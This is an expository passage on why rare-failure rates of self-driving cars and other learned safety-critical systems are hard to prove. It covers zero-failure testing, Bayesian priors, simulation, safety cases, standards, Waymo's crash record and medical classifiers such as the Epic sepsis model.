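Monitors and fallbacks reduce the risk from a network's mistakes but don't eliminate it. The remaining risk is hard to measure by testing the whole car and counting failures, because a safe car fails so rarely that even a long test may contain none.

### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a car has a probability *p* of failing in each hour, independently of the other hours. The chance that it runs for *n* hours without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*, or very nearly e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. An engineer who wants to show that the rate is below *p* needs a test that a car with exactly that rate would pass only 5% of the time. Setting e^(−*pn*) to 0.05 gives

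*n* = ln 20 / *p* ≈ 3/*p*.

If a system runs for 3/*p* hours without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below *p* per hour. Showing that the rate is below one in a billion per hour therefore takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure. One car running day and night would need about 342,000 years, and a fleet of 10,000 would need about 34 years.

This 95% confidence means that a car with a rate above the limit would pass at most one time in 20, not that the car has a 95% probability of being safe. If 100 companies each tested a car that was only just too dangerous, about five of the cars would pass.

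*Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, contains the best-known use of this rule. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, and dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance, and there could be no deaths in that time. With one death, the 3 in the rule becomes 4.7 and the distance rises to about 435 million miles.

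Measuring the death rate takes far longer than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating the rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths. A fleet about as safe as human drivers would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to reach that number, which would take the same hundred cars 400 years. A safer fleet would take even longer because deaths would be less frequent.

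Less serious events are easier to measure. There were 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 3.9 million miles without an injury would show that a car has a lower injury rate. But that wouldn't establish its death rate, because a car could avoid minor collisions very well and still fail in a rare situation that kills people.

A mailing-list reply, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, asks why the fleet should have only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover 275 million miles in just over five months and 8.8 billion in 14 years. Commercial fleets can drive distances that were out of reach for the test fleets of 2016, but Kalra and Paddock were asking what a company can prove *before* it sells the cars. If the company collects its evidence from 100,000 cars on public roads, the public bears the risk in the meantime.

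### The same problem in aircraft software

Engineers encountered this limit long before they put neural networks in cars. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. They calculated that, at that rate, a single computer would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average time to the first failure to 114 years.

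They also examined two shortcuts. The first is to fix each bug that testing reveals, plot the falling failure rate, and extend the line. In one program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% as engineers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The second shortcut is to run tests faster than real time. This can work for a system that acts once a day, where testing would take only 1.3 years if each test took a tenth of a second. But a flight computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so there is little idle time to skip.

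Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by another route. They imagined an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for *t*₀ hours without failing. On their assumptions, the chance that it runs for another *t* hours without failing is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

The program therefore has a 50% chance of running without failure for as many more hours as it already has. For a 50% chance of another billion hours, testers would first have to watch it run for a billion hours without failure.

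A target of one in a billion is less strict than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini note that 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years at that rate would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. An aircraft also has many critical systems, each of which adds to the risk.

These papers concern hand-written programs, so the shortage of test data is not unique to neural networks. But an engineer can read a short conventional program, or prove that it meets its specification, and so relies less on the billion hours of testing. Much less evidence of this kind exists for a network that recognises pedestrians.

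### What an update does to old evidence

A test record describes the version of the software that engineers tested. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) therefore restricts the evidence for a reliability claim to tests of the same version. If a company with a hundred cars installs new software every month, the cars cover only about 1.8 million miles per version. If no one dies over that distance, the company can conclude only that the death rate is below about 164 per 100 million miles, 150 times the human rate.

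Although most updates probably make the car safer, there is still reason to start testing again from zero after each one. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no upper limit on the harm a bad repair can do. Gaining confidence in a repair requires running the repaired program for a long time without seeing a failure that the repair caused.

Neural networks make this harder. A programmer who changes one line can often work out which other parts of the program depend on it, but retraining a network on photographs of wheelchair users may change millions of weights, and any of those changes could affect how it handles cyclists. The company can rerun all its old tests in a day, which will catch many such failures, but not new ones in situations the tests don't include.

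### Using what engineers already know

Before engineers test a car on the road, they inspect the brakes, test the parts and run simulations. Bayesian statistics can take what they learn into account. The engineers start with a *prior*, which gives a probability to each possible failure rate, and then update those probabilities with the results of the road test.

A test with no failures provides little information, so the answer depends heavily on the prior. An engineer who picks a prior for convenience may unknowingly choose one that is too optimistic. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use a more careful method, *conservative Bayesian inference*. The engineer states only what they can defend, such as 90% confidence that the car meets its design goal. The method then considers every prior that fits this statement and uses the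 one that gives the lowest confidence in the car.

Let *p* be the limit the company wants to prove, ε the stricter design goal, and θ the engineer's confidence, before the test, that the car meets that goal. For a test without failures, the worst prior puts probability θ on a rate of exactly ε and the rest on a rate just above *p*. After *n* miles, the confidence that the rate is within the limit is at least

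θ / (θ + (1 − θ)e^(−(*p* − ε)*n*)).

The table applies this formula to the human death rate, with a design goal 100 times stricter.

| Confidence before the test | Miles without a death needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 477 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

Good prior evidence can therefore cut the test to a quarter of its length. But in the last row, an engineer who is already 95% confident doesn't need to test at all, so most of the argument is now about where the prior confidence in the first column came from.

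Zhao and colleagues suggest using the share of similar, similarly checked systems that turned out to be free of safety faults. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer who started out knowing nothing should expect a method that has succeeded *n* times out of *n* to succeed again with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Reaching 90% takes eight successes, which means eight earlier cars that met the strict goal, and no company has a record showing this. A simple braking system that doesn't use learning is more likely to qualify, which is another reason to build one.

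A confident prior can also increase the amount of testing needed. Suppose the engineer was 90% confident and the test includes one death. If the lowest failure rate any car could have is 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, an example Zhao and colleagues use, the test has to grow from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, with no further deaths. The worst prior now puts the 90% on a car that would almost never kill anyone, so a single death is strong evidence that the car is in the bad 10%.

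The same approach can be used to reuse evidence after an update or a move to a new city. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) observes that companies often count their old record in full or discard it, and proposes counting part of it. With a weight of one half, 100 million miles without a failure in one city would count as 50 million in the next. This is sensible, but someone has to justify the choice of weight.

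*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes another approach, *confidence bootstrapping*, in which a company expands its fleet in stages as evidence accumulates, basing each stage on how long it can expect the cars to run without a failure. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a fleet that has driven 100 million miles without a death has a 95% chance of driving another 5.3 million without one. Deploying in stages limits how many people a bad design can hurt before the company finds out, though it doesn't prove that the cars are safe.

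### Simulating the dangerous moments

Most miles are uneventful, so a simulator can save a lot of time by skipping them. Suppose another car cuts in dangerously once in a million miles, and the self-driving car crashes in one of every 100 such cases. The crash rate is then one in 100 million miles, and a simulator that drove normally would need about a billion miles to produce ten crashes. If every run instead began with a cut-in, it would need only about 1,000 runs. Engineers could then multiply the 1% crash rate from those runs by the one-in-a-million chance of a cut-in per mile to get the crash rate per mile.

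Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues extended this idea in *Nature* in 2023. They trained the simulated drivers around the test car to behave dangerously at the moments that mattered most and normally otherwise. Because dangerous moments are also rare in training data, they removed the harmless moments and joined up the rest. They then weighted each crash by how likely the same behaviour would be in real traffic, so the result still estimated the ordinary crash rate. Their method needed 1,000 to 100,000 times less driving than normal simulation, which would reduce 275 million miles to between 2,750 and 275,000. They also used the method with a real car on test tracks, surrounded by virtual traffic.

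This is the strongest reply to Kalra and Paddock, but the accuracy of its estimate depends on the weights. If real drivers cut in twice as often as the model assumes, the crash rate from cut-ins is twice as high as the estimate. If the model never generates a mattress falling off a lorry, accelerated testing won't include one. Virtual traffic also mainly tests the car's decisions, because it doesn't show whether the cameras would have detected a real vehicle in low sun.

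In 2022, Andrea Stocco, Brian Pulfer and Paolo Tonella compared simulated failures with real ones by testing driving networks on a small physical car and its simulated twin, with many kinds of image corruption and attack. Many results carried over, but they also found gaps serious enough to undermine tests done only in simulation. Similarly, the Delft drone team's simulator predicted lap times well but not crashes. A model car differs greatly from a robotaxi, and commercial simulators are surely better, but a company that relies on simulation should still show that its simulator reproduces the failures its own cars have had.

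Littlewood and Strigini anticipated this problem in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), their look back at the 1993 paper. They wrote that computers had become fast enough to run very long tests, so the limit was now whether anyone could trust the test equipment and the program that checks each result. If there is a 1% chance that a flaw in the simulator hides crashes, a billion simulated miles can't make anyone more than about 99% confident that the vehicle is safe.

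### Errors by class of situation

Testers can measure the error in each kind of situation instead of measuring one overall failure rate. Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023), in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, apply this to a network that detects obstacles in front of a freight train with no staff on board. They analyse the network's layers to sort images into classes, then use statistical tests to estimate the remaining chance of error, with an upper confidence limit. Because the classes come from the network's structure, testers can check that they have exercised all of it, which a random set of photographs doesn't guarantee.

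The zero-failure rule applies to each class separately. Showing that the error rate for one class is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 images without a mistake, so 100 classes take about 300,000. Testing that many images is feasible, and testing each class separately prevents good results in common situations from hiding bad ones in rare situations.

Peleska and colleagues then calculate how often the whole detection system would fail. The train goes into a safe state unless all three units, each with two channels, agree. They conclude that this design could keep dangerous failures below one in 10 million hours, even with cameras alone, for trains travelling at up to 120 km/h. They consider this unachievable for high-speed passenger trains. Testing the same claim directly would take one train 30 million hours, or about 3,400 years.

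The calculation avoids those 3,400 years by assuming that the channels fail independently. A shared cause such as fog would make joint misses far more common, as heavy snow does for a camera network and its monitor. For this design, evidence that the cameras don't share causes of failure matters more than the accuracy of any one camera.

### A safety case for one hazard

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It combines several kinds of evidence, none of which is enough to support the claim alone. The following example uses invented numbers and covers the hazard of a car hitting a pedestrian.

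The main claim is that the car, when driving below 50 km/h on dry city streets in daylight, hits a pedestrian through its own error at most once in 10 million hours.

1. The car meets at most 20 pedestrians an hour for whom it has to brake. *Evidence:* driving logs from the same streets.
2. The camera network misses at most one in 10,000 of them for long enough to matter. *Evidence:* 30,000 randomly chosen encounters without such a miss.
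3. When the network misses a pedestrian, the backup fails to prevent a collision at most once in 20,000 times.
   - The backup's laser detector finds every object more than half a metre tall within 30 metres. *Evidence:* a proof about the algorithm and measurements of the scanner.
   - The brakes stop the car within 23 metres from 50 km/h. *Evidence:* track tests.
   - Conditions that blind the camera almost never blind the laser scanner. *Evidence:* a study of shared causes, and tests in those conditions.
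4. The car does not drive in rain or darkness. *Evidence:* tests of the sensors that detect them.
5. The cars on the road run the version that the engineers tested. *Evidence:* release records.

The first three claims give 20 × 1/10,000 × 1/20,000, which is one in 10 million per hour. Checking the third claim by driving alone would take as long as testing the main claim directly. The company would need 60,000 cases in which the network had missed a pedestrian, and collecting them would take 600 million encounters, or 30 million hours of driving. Splitting the problem up saves testing only because of the proof and the track tests. Almost all the remaining doubt is about whether the camera and the scanner fail together.

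Writing the argument out helps a reviewer find what is missing. If a laser detector has been proved to work only for stationary objects, the case doesn't cover a child who runs into the road, so it needs another branch for children or a lower speed near schools. The reviewer should also notice that overall confidence falls as the case relies on more claims. If the first two claims each hold with 95% confidence, the company can be only 90% confident that both hold.

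A safety case can still persuade people for bad reasons, since the company that writes it wants to sell the car. Littlewood and Strigini criticise standards that list good practices for critical software without evidence of how well those practices work. For example, nobody systematically records how often a property that engineers "proved" later turns out to be false. They want engineers to state how confident they are in each claim, even when that confidence is too low to justify putting the system into service.

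### Standards and rules

Older standards mostly deal with parts that break. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, recommends statistical testing but also says that very high reliability is extremely difficult to demonstrate that way. According to the National Academies, ISO 26262 adapts the requirements of IEC 61508 to road vehicles, and ISO 21448 covers systems that work as intended but face a situation they can't handle. A network that misses a child in a carnival costume falls under ISO 21448, because nothing in the network has broken.

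UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is based on the safety case. According to the National Academies, the developer must support every safety claim with evidence and reasoning, and the case must cover design decisions, risk assessments, tests and safeguards. The standard doesn't require a set number of test miles or a passing score. Peleska and colleagues would apply UL 4600 only to the train's learned obstacle detector and certify the rest of the train under conventional railway standards.

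The international standards body ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a provisional specification for artificial intelligence in road vehicles, in December 2024. ISO can issue provisional specifications faster than full standards. Developers who follow ISO/PAS 8800 set safety requirements for the learned component and its data, build an argument that the component meets them, and keep checking after the car goes on sale.

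The European Union Aviation Safety Agency issued guidance in March 2024 for learned systems that assist a human or work alongside one. An applicant has to define the conditions of use, show that the data cover them, and show that the trained network performs as required within them. The agency proposed formal specifications in November 2025. Neither the guidance nor the proposal would allow a network to fly an airliner without human oversight.

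The United Nations forum that writes vehicle rules for many countries approved automated lane keeping on motorways, then drafted rules for automated driving in general, with a vote planned for June 2026. Under the draft, a manufacturer must have a safety management system and a safety case, show that its vehicles pass track and road tests, and report what happens after they enter service.

The National Academies note that America's aviation regulator normally works with a developer from early on, while its road-safety regulator more often gets involved near the end. Their committee wants makers to demonstrate safety before wide use, instead of waiting for accident investigations. It also judges that existing government guidance on AI isn't enough on its own for safety-critical systems.

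### The National Academies on why networks fall short

The committee's main technical finding is that learned components "rely on statistical assumptions that discount rare events" and can't guarantee the same performance in all conditions. Training usually minimises the average error. If a situation makes up one image in 100,000, getting it wrong every time adds only 0.001 percentage points to that average, so fixing those errors barely lowers it.

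The National Academies also emphasise that a network's fullest specification is its training examples, which are always incomplete. The network may also learn the wrong lesson from them. One system meant to tell bears from dogs treated background snow as evidence of a bear. The committee recommends listing the situations a system will face and setting a separate accuracy target for each, stricter where a mistake would do more harm. A separate team should collect its own test data, so that it doesn't repeat the designers' oversights.

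No such list can be complete in an open environment. The committee therefore calls for an "outer loop", in which a system detects something new, people find out what it is and collect examples, and engineers retrain and recheck the network. If a new kind of electric scooter appears, for instance, the cars should first give it plenty of room. The company then collects pictures of it, retrains the network to recognise it and adjusts how the cars behave around it.

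These findings are the expert judgement of a committee that did no experiments of its own and described the field as it stood at the end of 2024. Its conclusions rest on much of the same published research as the earlier arguments about distribution shift and adversarial examples, so they don't independently confirm those arguments. They do show that specialists in machine learning and safety engineering could agree on which weaknesses matter most, even though they usually judge systems by different standards. The members also know from experience where engineering practice falls short, which published experiments rarely measure. The National Academies say the report "does not advocate for the public to broadly trust" these systems and aims instead to inform people about the risks and benefits.

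The committee says that developers must redesign learned components to keep a verified level of accuracy throughout their operating conditions. Developers can verify moderate accuracy in a known list of situations, but they can't run enough tests to verify a rate of one error in a billion. The committee's other recommendation, to make the whole system safe even when its network makes errors, is therefore more practical.

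The outer loop creates the second difficulty, since every pass produces a new version of the network with little operating evidence of its own. A company that retrains weekly will fix the scooter problem quickly but may never drive 275 million miles on one version. If it waits to drive that far before retraining, its cars will keep misjudging scooters. It can reduce this conflict by leaving the emergency braking system unchanged while it retrains the network, so that evidence about the brakes and their detector keeps accumulating.

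## The operating record of robotaxis and medical classifiers

Lewis and Denning thought the only way to come to trust a network in new situations was to try it there and build confidence slowly. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has done this on public streets with driverless taxis that rely on neural networks in a closed loop and an open environment. The taxis' crash record is the strongest field evidence against the view that learned systems can't cope with open environments.

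### Waymo's crashes through June 2026

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo's total | Expected from human drivers | Reduction (95% interval) |
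|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 | 82% (77–85%) |

The totals follow from the differences and percentages Waymo reports. It had 55 fewer serious crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 94.82%, so the human total would have been 55 / 0.9482 = 58 and Waymo's was three.

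Three serious crashes are enough to conclude firmly that Waymo's rate is below the human rate. Counts of rare, independent events follow a Poisson distribution, so if Waymo's cars had serious crashes as often as human drivers, the chance of three or fewer over this distance would be about 2 × 10⁻²¹. A true average of 8.8 would give a 2.5% chance of three or fewer, and a true average of 0.62 would give a 2.5% chance of three or more. Waymo's true rate is therefore probably between 1% and 15% of the human rate.

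So luck can't explain the result, and any serious error would have to be in the comparison with human drivers. The estimate for human drivers would have to be more than six times too high before the interval for serious crashes included equal rates. San Francisco matters most because it accounts for less than a third of the miles but more than half of the 58 serious crashes expected of human drivers. Two of Waymo's three serious crashes happened there. Outside San Francisco, Waymo had one serious crash, in Phoenix, compared with about 25 expected of human drivers.

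### How the human benchmark is built

Since 2021, a federal order has required American operators of automated vehicles to report crashes, including many too minor for a human driver to report. Crash figures for human drivers come from police reports, so Waymo's comparisons focus on injuries and airbag deployments, which both sources record more reliably than scratches and dents.

Crash rates for robotaxis and human drivers must also count the same thing. American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles, but 3.3 *crashed vehicles* per million miles. Waymo counts its own vehicles in crashes, so its rate should be compared with a rate of crashed vehicles. Using the rate of crashes instead would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

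Waymo corrects the human crash rate for unreported crashes, using a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes never reach the police. It therefore counts every 100 reported injury crashes as about 147. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles instead of 3.77, and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't make this correction for serious-injury or airbag crashes, which if anything makes human drivers look better in those comparisons.

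The last adjustment is for location. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8. If the taxis do 70% of their driving downtown, they should be compared with a human rate of 4.8. Waymo does this calculation with real crash and mileage data for small areas of each city. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages.

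The definition of a serious crash favours Waymo in one respect. A Waymo crash counts only if both the company's federal report and the police report list the injury as serious or fatal, while a human driver's crash needs only the police report. If Waymo can't obtain the police report in time, it marks the case "unknown". If ten such crashes had really been serious, the total would be 13, still 78% below the human figure, with an interval of 62% to 88%.

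### Who did the studies

The main peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million miles through January 2025 and divides crashes into 11 types. The largest improvement over the human benchmark was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where injury crashes were 96% less frequent. Waymo's latest figures cover almost five times the distance and show the same 96% reduction, with 15 such crashes against 404 expected, so the advantage has lasted as the fleet and its territory grew. Injury crashes in which one vehicle runs into the back of another were only 48% less frequent, and they now make up almost half of Waymo's total.

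Liability claims are another measure of Waymo's safety, since each one means that someone thought the company owed them money. Luigi Di Lillo of the reinsurer Swiss Re led a study with Waymo of 25.3 million miles driven by its cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the results: Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers overall. Compared with people driving the newest cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so modern safety equipment explains little of the difference. But three of the study's six authors also worked on the 56.7-million-mile study, so the two are less independent than their methods suggest. Washington (2026), in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*, reports that NAMIC, an association of American insurers, still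 wants credible claims data on the causes and repair costs of crashes, as well as their frequency.

The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the operators' accounts of 977 incidents from 2021 to 2024. They judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police, ignoring the cars' expensive sensors and company markings. Driverless Waymo cars had 64 crashes that met this standard in 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% below the human rate of 4.06. Waymo drove a larger share of its miles in Phoenix than human drivers did, but weighting the human rates by Waymo's mileage in each city still gives a reduction of 67%.

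The reduction in San Francisco was only 35%, and with 25 crashes the interval runs from about 4% to 58%. The reduction probably looks smaller partly because some human crashes go unrecorded. Waymo (2025) notes that Californian police records systematically leave out crashes that only damage property. Injuries occurred in 53% of recorded human crashes in the San Francisco area but in only 29% in Phoenix, which fits that explanation. For injury crashes alone, Waymo's rate in San Francisco was about 75% lower than the human rate.

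The choice of area also affects the comparison with human drivers. Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo with drivers across the whole urban region, including Oakland, who had 1.27 police-reported injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's benchmark for the streets it uses in San Francisco is 6.71, or about 4.6 before correcting for unreported crashes. The two benchmarks also differ in years and methods, but they are more than three times apart, so the size of Waymo's advantage depends heavily on which one is used. Waymo still has a much lower rate of injury crashes than human drivers under both methods.

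### Empty cars and operators' accounts

An empty driverless taxi has nobody inside to injure, and 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS sample were empty. Among the 33 with passengers, 15 crashes caused an injury or were of unknown severity. If the empty cars had had such crashes at the same rate, the total would have been about 29 instead of 21. Human drivers would have had about 75 injury crashes over the same distance, so Waymo's advantage shrinks but remains large. Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes.

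*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) measured how occupancy affected injury rates in crashes of automated driving systems (ADS) across all operators. Among fairly severe crashes, 28% of those involving driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. When only occupied driverless cars were counted, the figure rose to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap.

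Teoh and colleagues were independent of Waymo, but they relied on its mileage figures and on crash descriptions written by the operators. When Jang used a language model to analyse the same kind of description, it identified only seven of the 26 crashes in which the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle. He thinks the operators' framing caused these errors. He therefore based his own estimate on the recorded contact points, and found that in rear-end crashes automated cars hit another vehicle only about once for every eight times they were hit. For human drivers the ratio is one to one. His estimate supports the IIHS finding that Waymo cars rarely run into the car ahead, and it doesn't depend on anyone's description of the crash.

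### Deaths and the 275-million-mile test

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths, and says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically reliable one. According to IIHS data, human drivers in the four cities were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would be involved in about six over Waymo's 271.3 million miles, which is too few for a reliable comparison.

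At the human rate, Waymo cars would have been expected to be in six fatal crashes, so one or two crashes change the conclusion. If they had been in none, we could say with 95% confidence that their rate was at most half the human one. With one, the limit would be 79% of the human rate. With two, we could no longer rule out that Waymo's rate was as high as that of human drivers, even if other people caused both crashes.

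The total is also just short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, although Waymo drives millions of miles a week and has presumably passed that figure since June. Mileage alone doesn't settle the matter, because the test allows no deaths, uses a death rate that includes freeways, and applies to a single version of the car. Waymo drove about 100 million of its miles in the first half of 2026, and its figures combine many versions of the hardware and software. The company says splitting the miles by version would leave too few crashes in each group for a reliable comparison. Its record is good evidence that its process for developing and releasing new versions works, but weaker evidence about the current version.

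### What a crash rate leaves out

Waymo chooses where its taxis drive. Its comparison with human drivers excludes freeways because it has driven few miles on them so far. The cities it serves get almost no snow, and according to Quartz, the cars use only roads that Waymo has mapped beforehand. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes in the IIHS sample happened where the speed limit was 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Waymo suspended service in Atlanta after its cars could not cope with floods, according to a headline in Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). Withdrawing the cars is sensible, but it means that the crash rate is weak evidence of how they drive in a flood.

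When a Waymo car encounters an unusual situation, it can request information about its surroundings from remote staff. Waymo says this has helped it expand safely. The crash rate therefore measures the cars, maps, safeguards and staff together. That fits the National Academies' argument that safety is a property of the whole system, but the rate doesn't measure how often the networks would have failed without the rest of the system.

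The crash count leaves out some harm. It doesn't include cases where a taxi blocks a fire engine or drives through a red light without hitting anything. If a taxi brakes so suddenly that two cars behind it collide with each other, that crash is also left out, because Waymo includes only crashes in which something touched its own vehicle. It does this to match police data, which also leave out vehicles that nobody touched. If another car runs into a stopped Waymo, the crash does count.

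Human drivers are also a fairly low standard, because some are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues warn that a lower crash rate than this doesn't by itself make a vehicle "safe". If Waymo's cars averaged 15 miles per hour, they drove for about 18 million hours and had a serious crash every six million hours. Human drivers would have had one about every 310,000 hours. Aviation's target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours is about 170 times stricter than Waymo's rate, although that rate includes crashes that other people caused.

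A low average can also hide a situation that Waymo's cars always handle wrongly. If such a situation arose once in 100 million miles, the cars would have encountered it about three times so far. Three extra injury crashes would not stand out among 183. As the fleet grows, the cars and the people around them would encounter it more often.

### Other operators

Waymo's results don't carry over to other companies. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared early driverless operations in San Francisco. Waymo had about 14 crashes of all severities per million miles, slightly fewer than the 15.5 for human Uber drivers. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that has since closed its robotaxi service, had around 60. Cruise had driven only about three-quarters of a million miles, but that was enough to show a large difference between two companies using similar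 technology in the same city.

At the University of Michigan, Liu, Wang and colleagues tested Autoware.Universe, a freely available driving system, in simulation and on a track (*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, 2026). It showed six of the 14 skills tested and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. Like Waymo's system, it was designed to drive without supervision, so being designed for that does not by itself make a system as safe as Waymo's.

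Outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate for most other operators. The federal order requires companies to report crashes but not miles, and according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. Amazon's Zoox had ten crashes in the IIHS sample that someone might have reported to the police. Whether that is a good record depends on how far its cars drove. The American reporting system does not cover Chinese companies' fleets in China.

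Tesla's cars had driven only about 380,000 miles without a human driver by late July 2026, according to 凤凰网 (Ifeng), in *IIHS权威认证！Waymo自动驾驶事故率比人类低68%* (2026). By Waymo's human benchmark, average drivers would have about 1.4 injury crashes over that distance. Even a record with no injury crashes would be weak evidence of safety, because a car exactly as dangerous as a human driver would have about a 24% chance of the same result.

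### Breast screening in Sweden

When a medical classifier built at one hospital is used at another, the patients, machines and practices may differ. In other respects, medical classifiers look like an easier case than robotaxis, because they only assign a label or a score and their task stays the same from one patient to the next.

The best evidence for using medical classifiers comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two procedures. In the standard procedure, two radiologists examined every set of X-rays. In the other, a neural network first scored each set for risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist then examined sets scored 1 to 9, and two examined sets scored 10, with the system's marks on suspicious areas to help them. A radiologist always made the final decision.

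Radiologists with AI support found 338 cancers, against 262 in the standard group, and did 44% fewer readings. Finding more cancers isn't necessarily better, because some would never have caused harm. The trial's main measure was therefore *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in 2026 that there were 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the standard group, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end of that range was below 1.20, the limit the trial had set for calling the new procedure no worse, but the trial did not show that AI support reduces interval cancers. The false alarm rate was about the same in both groups.

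The trial provides cleaner evidence than Waymo's. It assigned each woman to a procedure at random, so the two groups were alike and nobody had to construct a benchmark. But it tested one AI system in one part of Sweden, mostly with one make of X-ray machine and with experienced radiologists. It also tested the classifier together with a radiologist, so it doesn't show that the system could work alone.

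### A sepsis model at a new hospital

Epic, a large American medical-records software company, sold a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of hospitals used it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

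Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model missed 1,709 of them, or 67%. It still raised alerts for 18% of all stays, and only 12% of those alerts were for patients who had sepsis. The model scored a patient with sepsis higher than a patient without it 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Epic had reported 76% to 83%.

Epic objected that hospitals need to tune the model before they use it. Choosing a different alert level would trade missed cases against false alarms, but it wouldn't change the 63%, which depends only on how the model ranks patients. Some of the gap may come from different definitions of sepsis, since the Michigan team used clinical criteria and Epic had relied partly on billing codes. In the bound by Ben-David and colleagues, λ measures this kind of disagreement.

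The model was a weighted sum of patient data, not a deep network. Its failure is therefore not evidence against deep learning in particular, but it shows that a simple, readable formula can fail when it is used in a new place.

The model was also part of a closed loop, although it only produced a score. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders tests and antibiotics, and those orders go into the record that the model uses. In 2024, Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, reported that the model ranked patients about as well as chance when they counted only the scores from before doctors had recognised the illness, so much of its apparent skill had come from information produced by the doctors' own suspicions.

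So whether a system only classifies doesn't reliably indicate how controlled its conditions are. The sepsis model only had to sort patients into two groups, but Epic did not control who the patients were, how doctors treated them or how each hospital defined sepsis. Waymo's cars have to act among strangers, but the company controls the sensors, the maps, the software and the choice of streets, and can call the cars back when it floods. It also measures the results in each city. The Swedish radiologists had a narrow task, a fixed procedure and the authority to overrule the software.

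Medical classifiers are easier than robotaxis to test before anyone relies on them. A hospital can run a classifier on its own patients without showing doctors the scores, and count the errors later. The Michigan team needed less than 11 months of records to find out how poorly the sepsis model worked there. A car company can similarly run its software while a human drives, but that doesn't show what would have happened if the software had been steering.

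## Incidents, recalls and investigations

A crash rate doesn't show what happened in each crash. Investigators can often reconstruct that from logs and video, then work out how the failure came about and whether the fault lay in a neural network, the software around it or a person's decision. But investigations alone don't give a failure rate, because they leave out the drives on which nothing went wrong.

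### The death in Tempe

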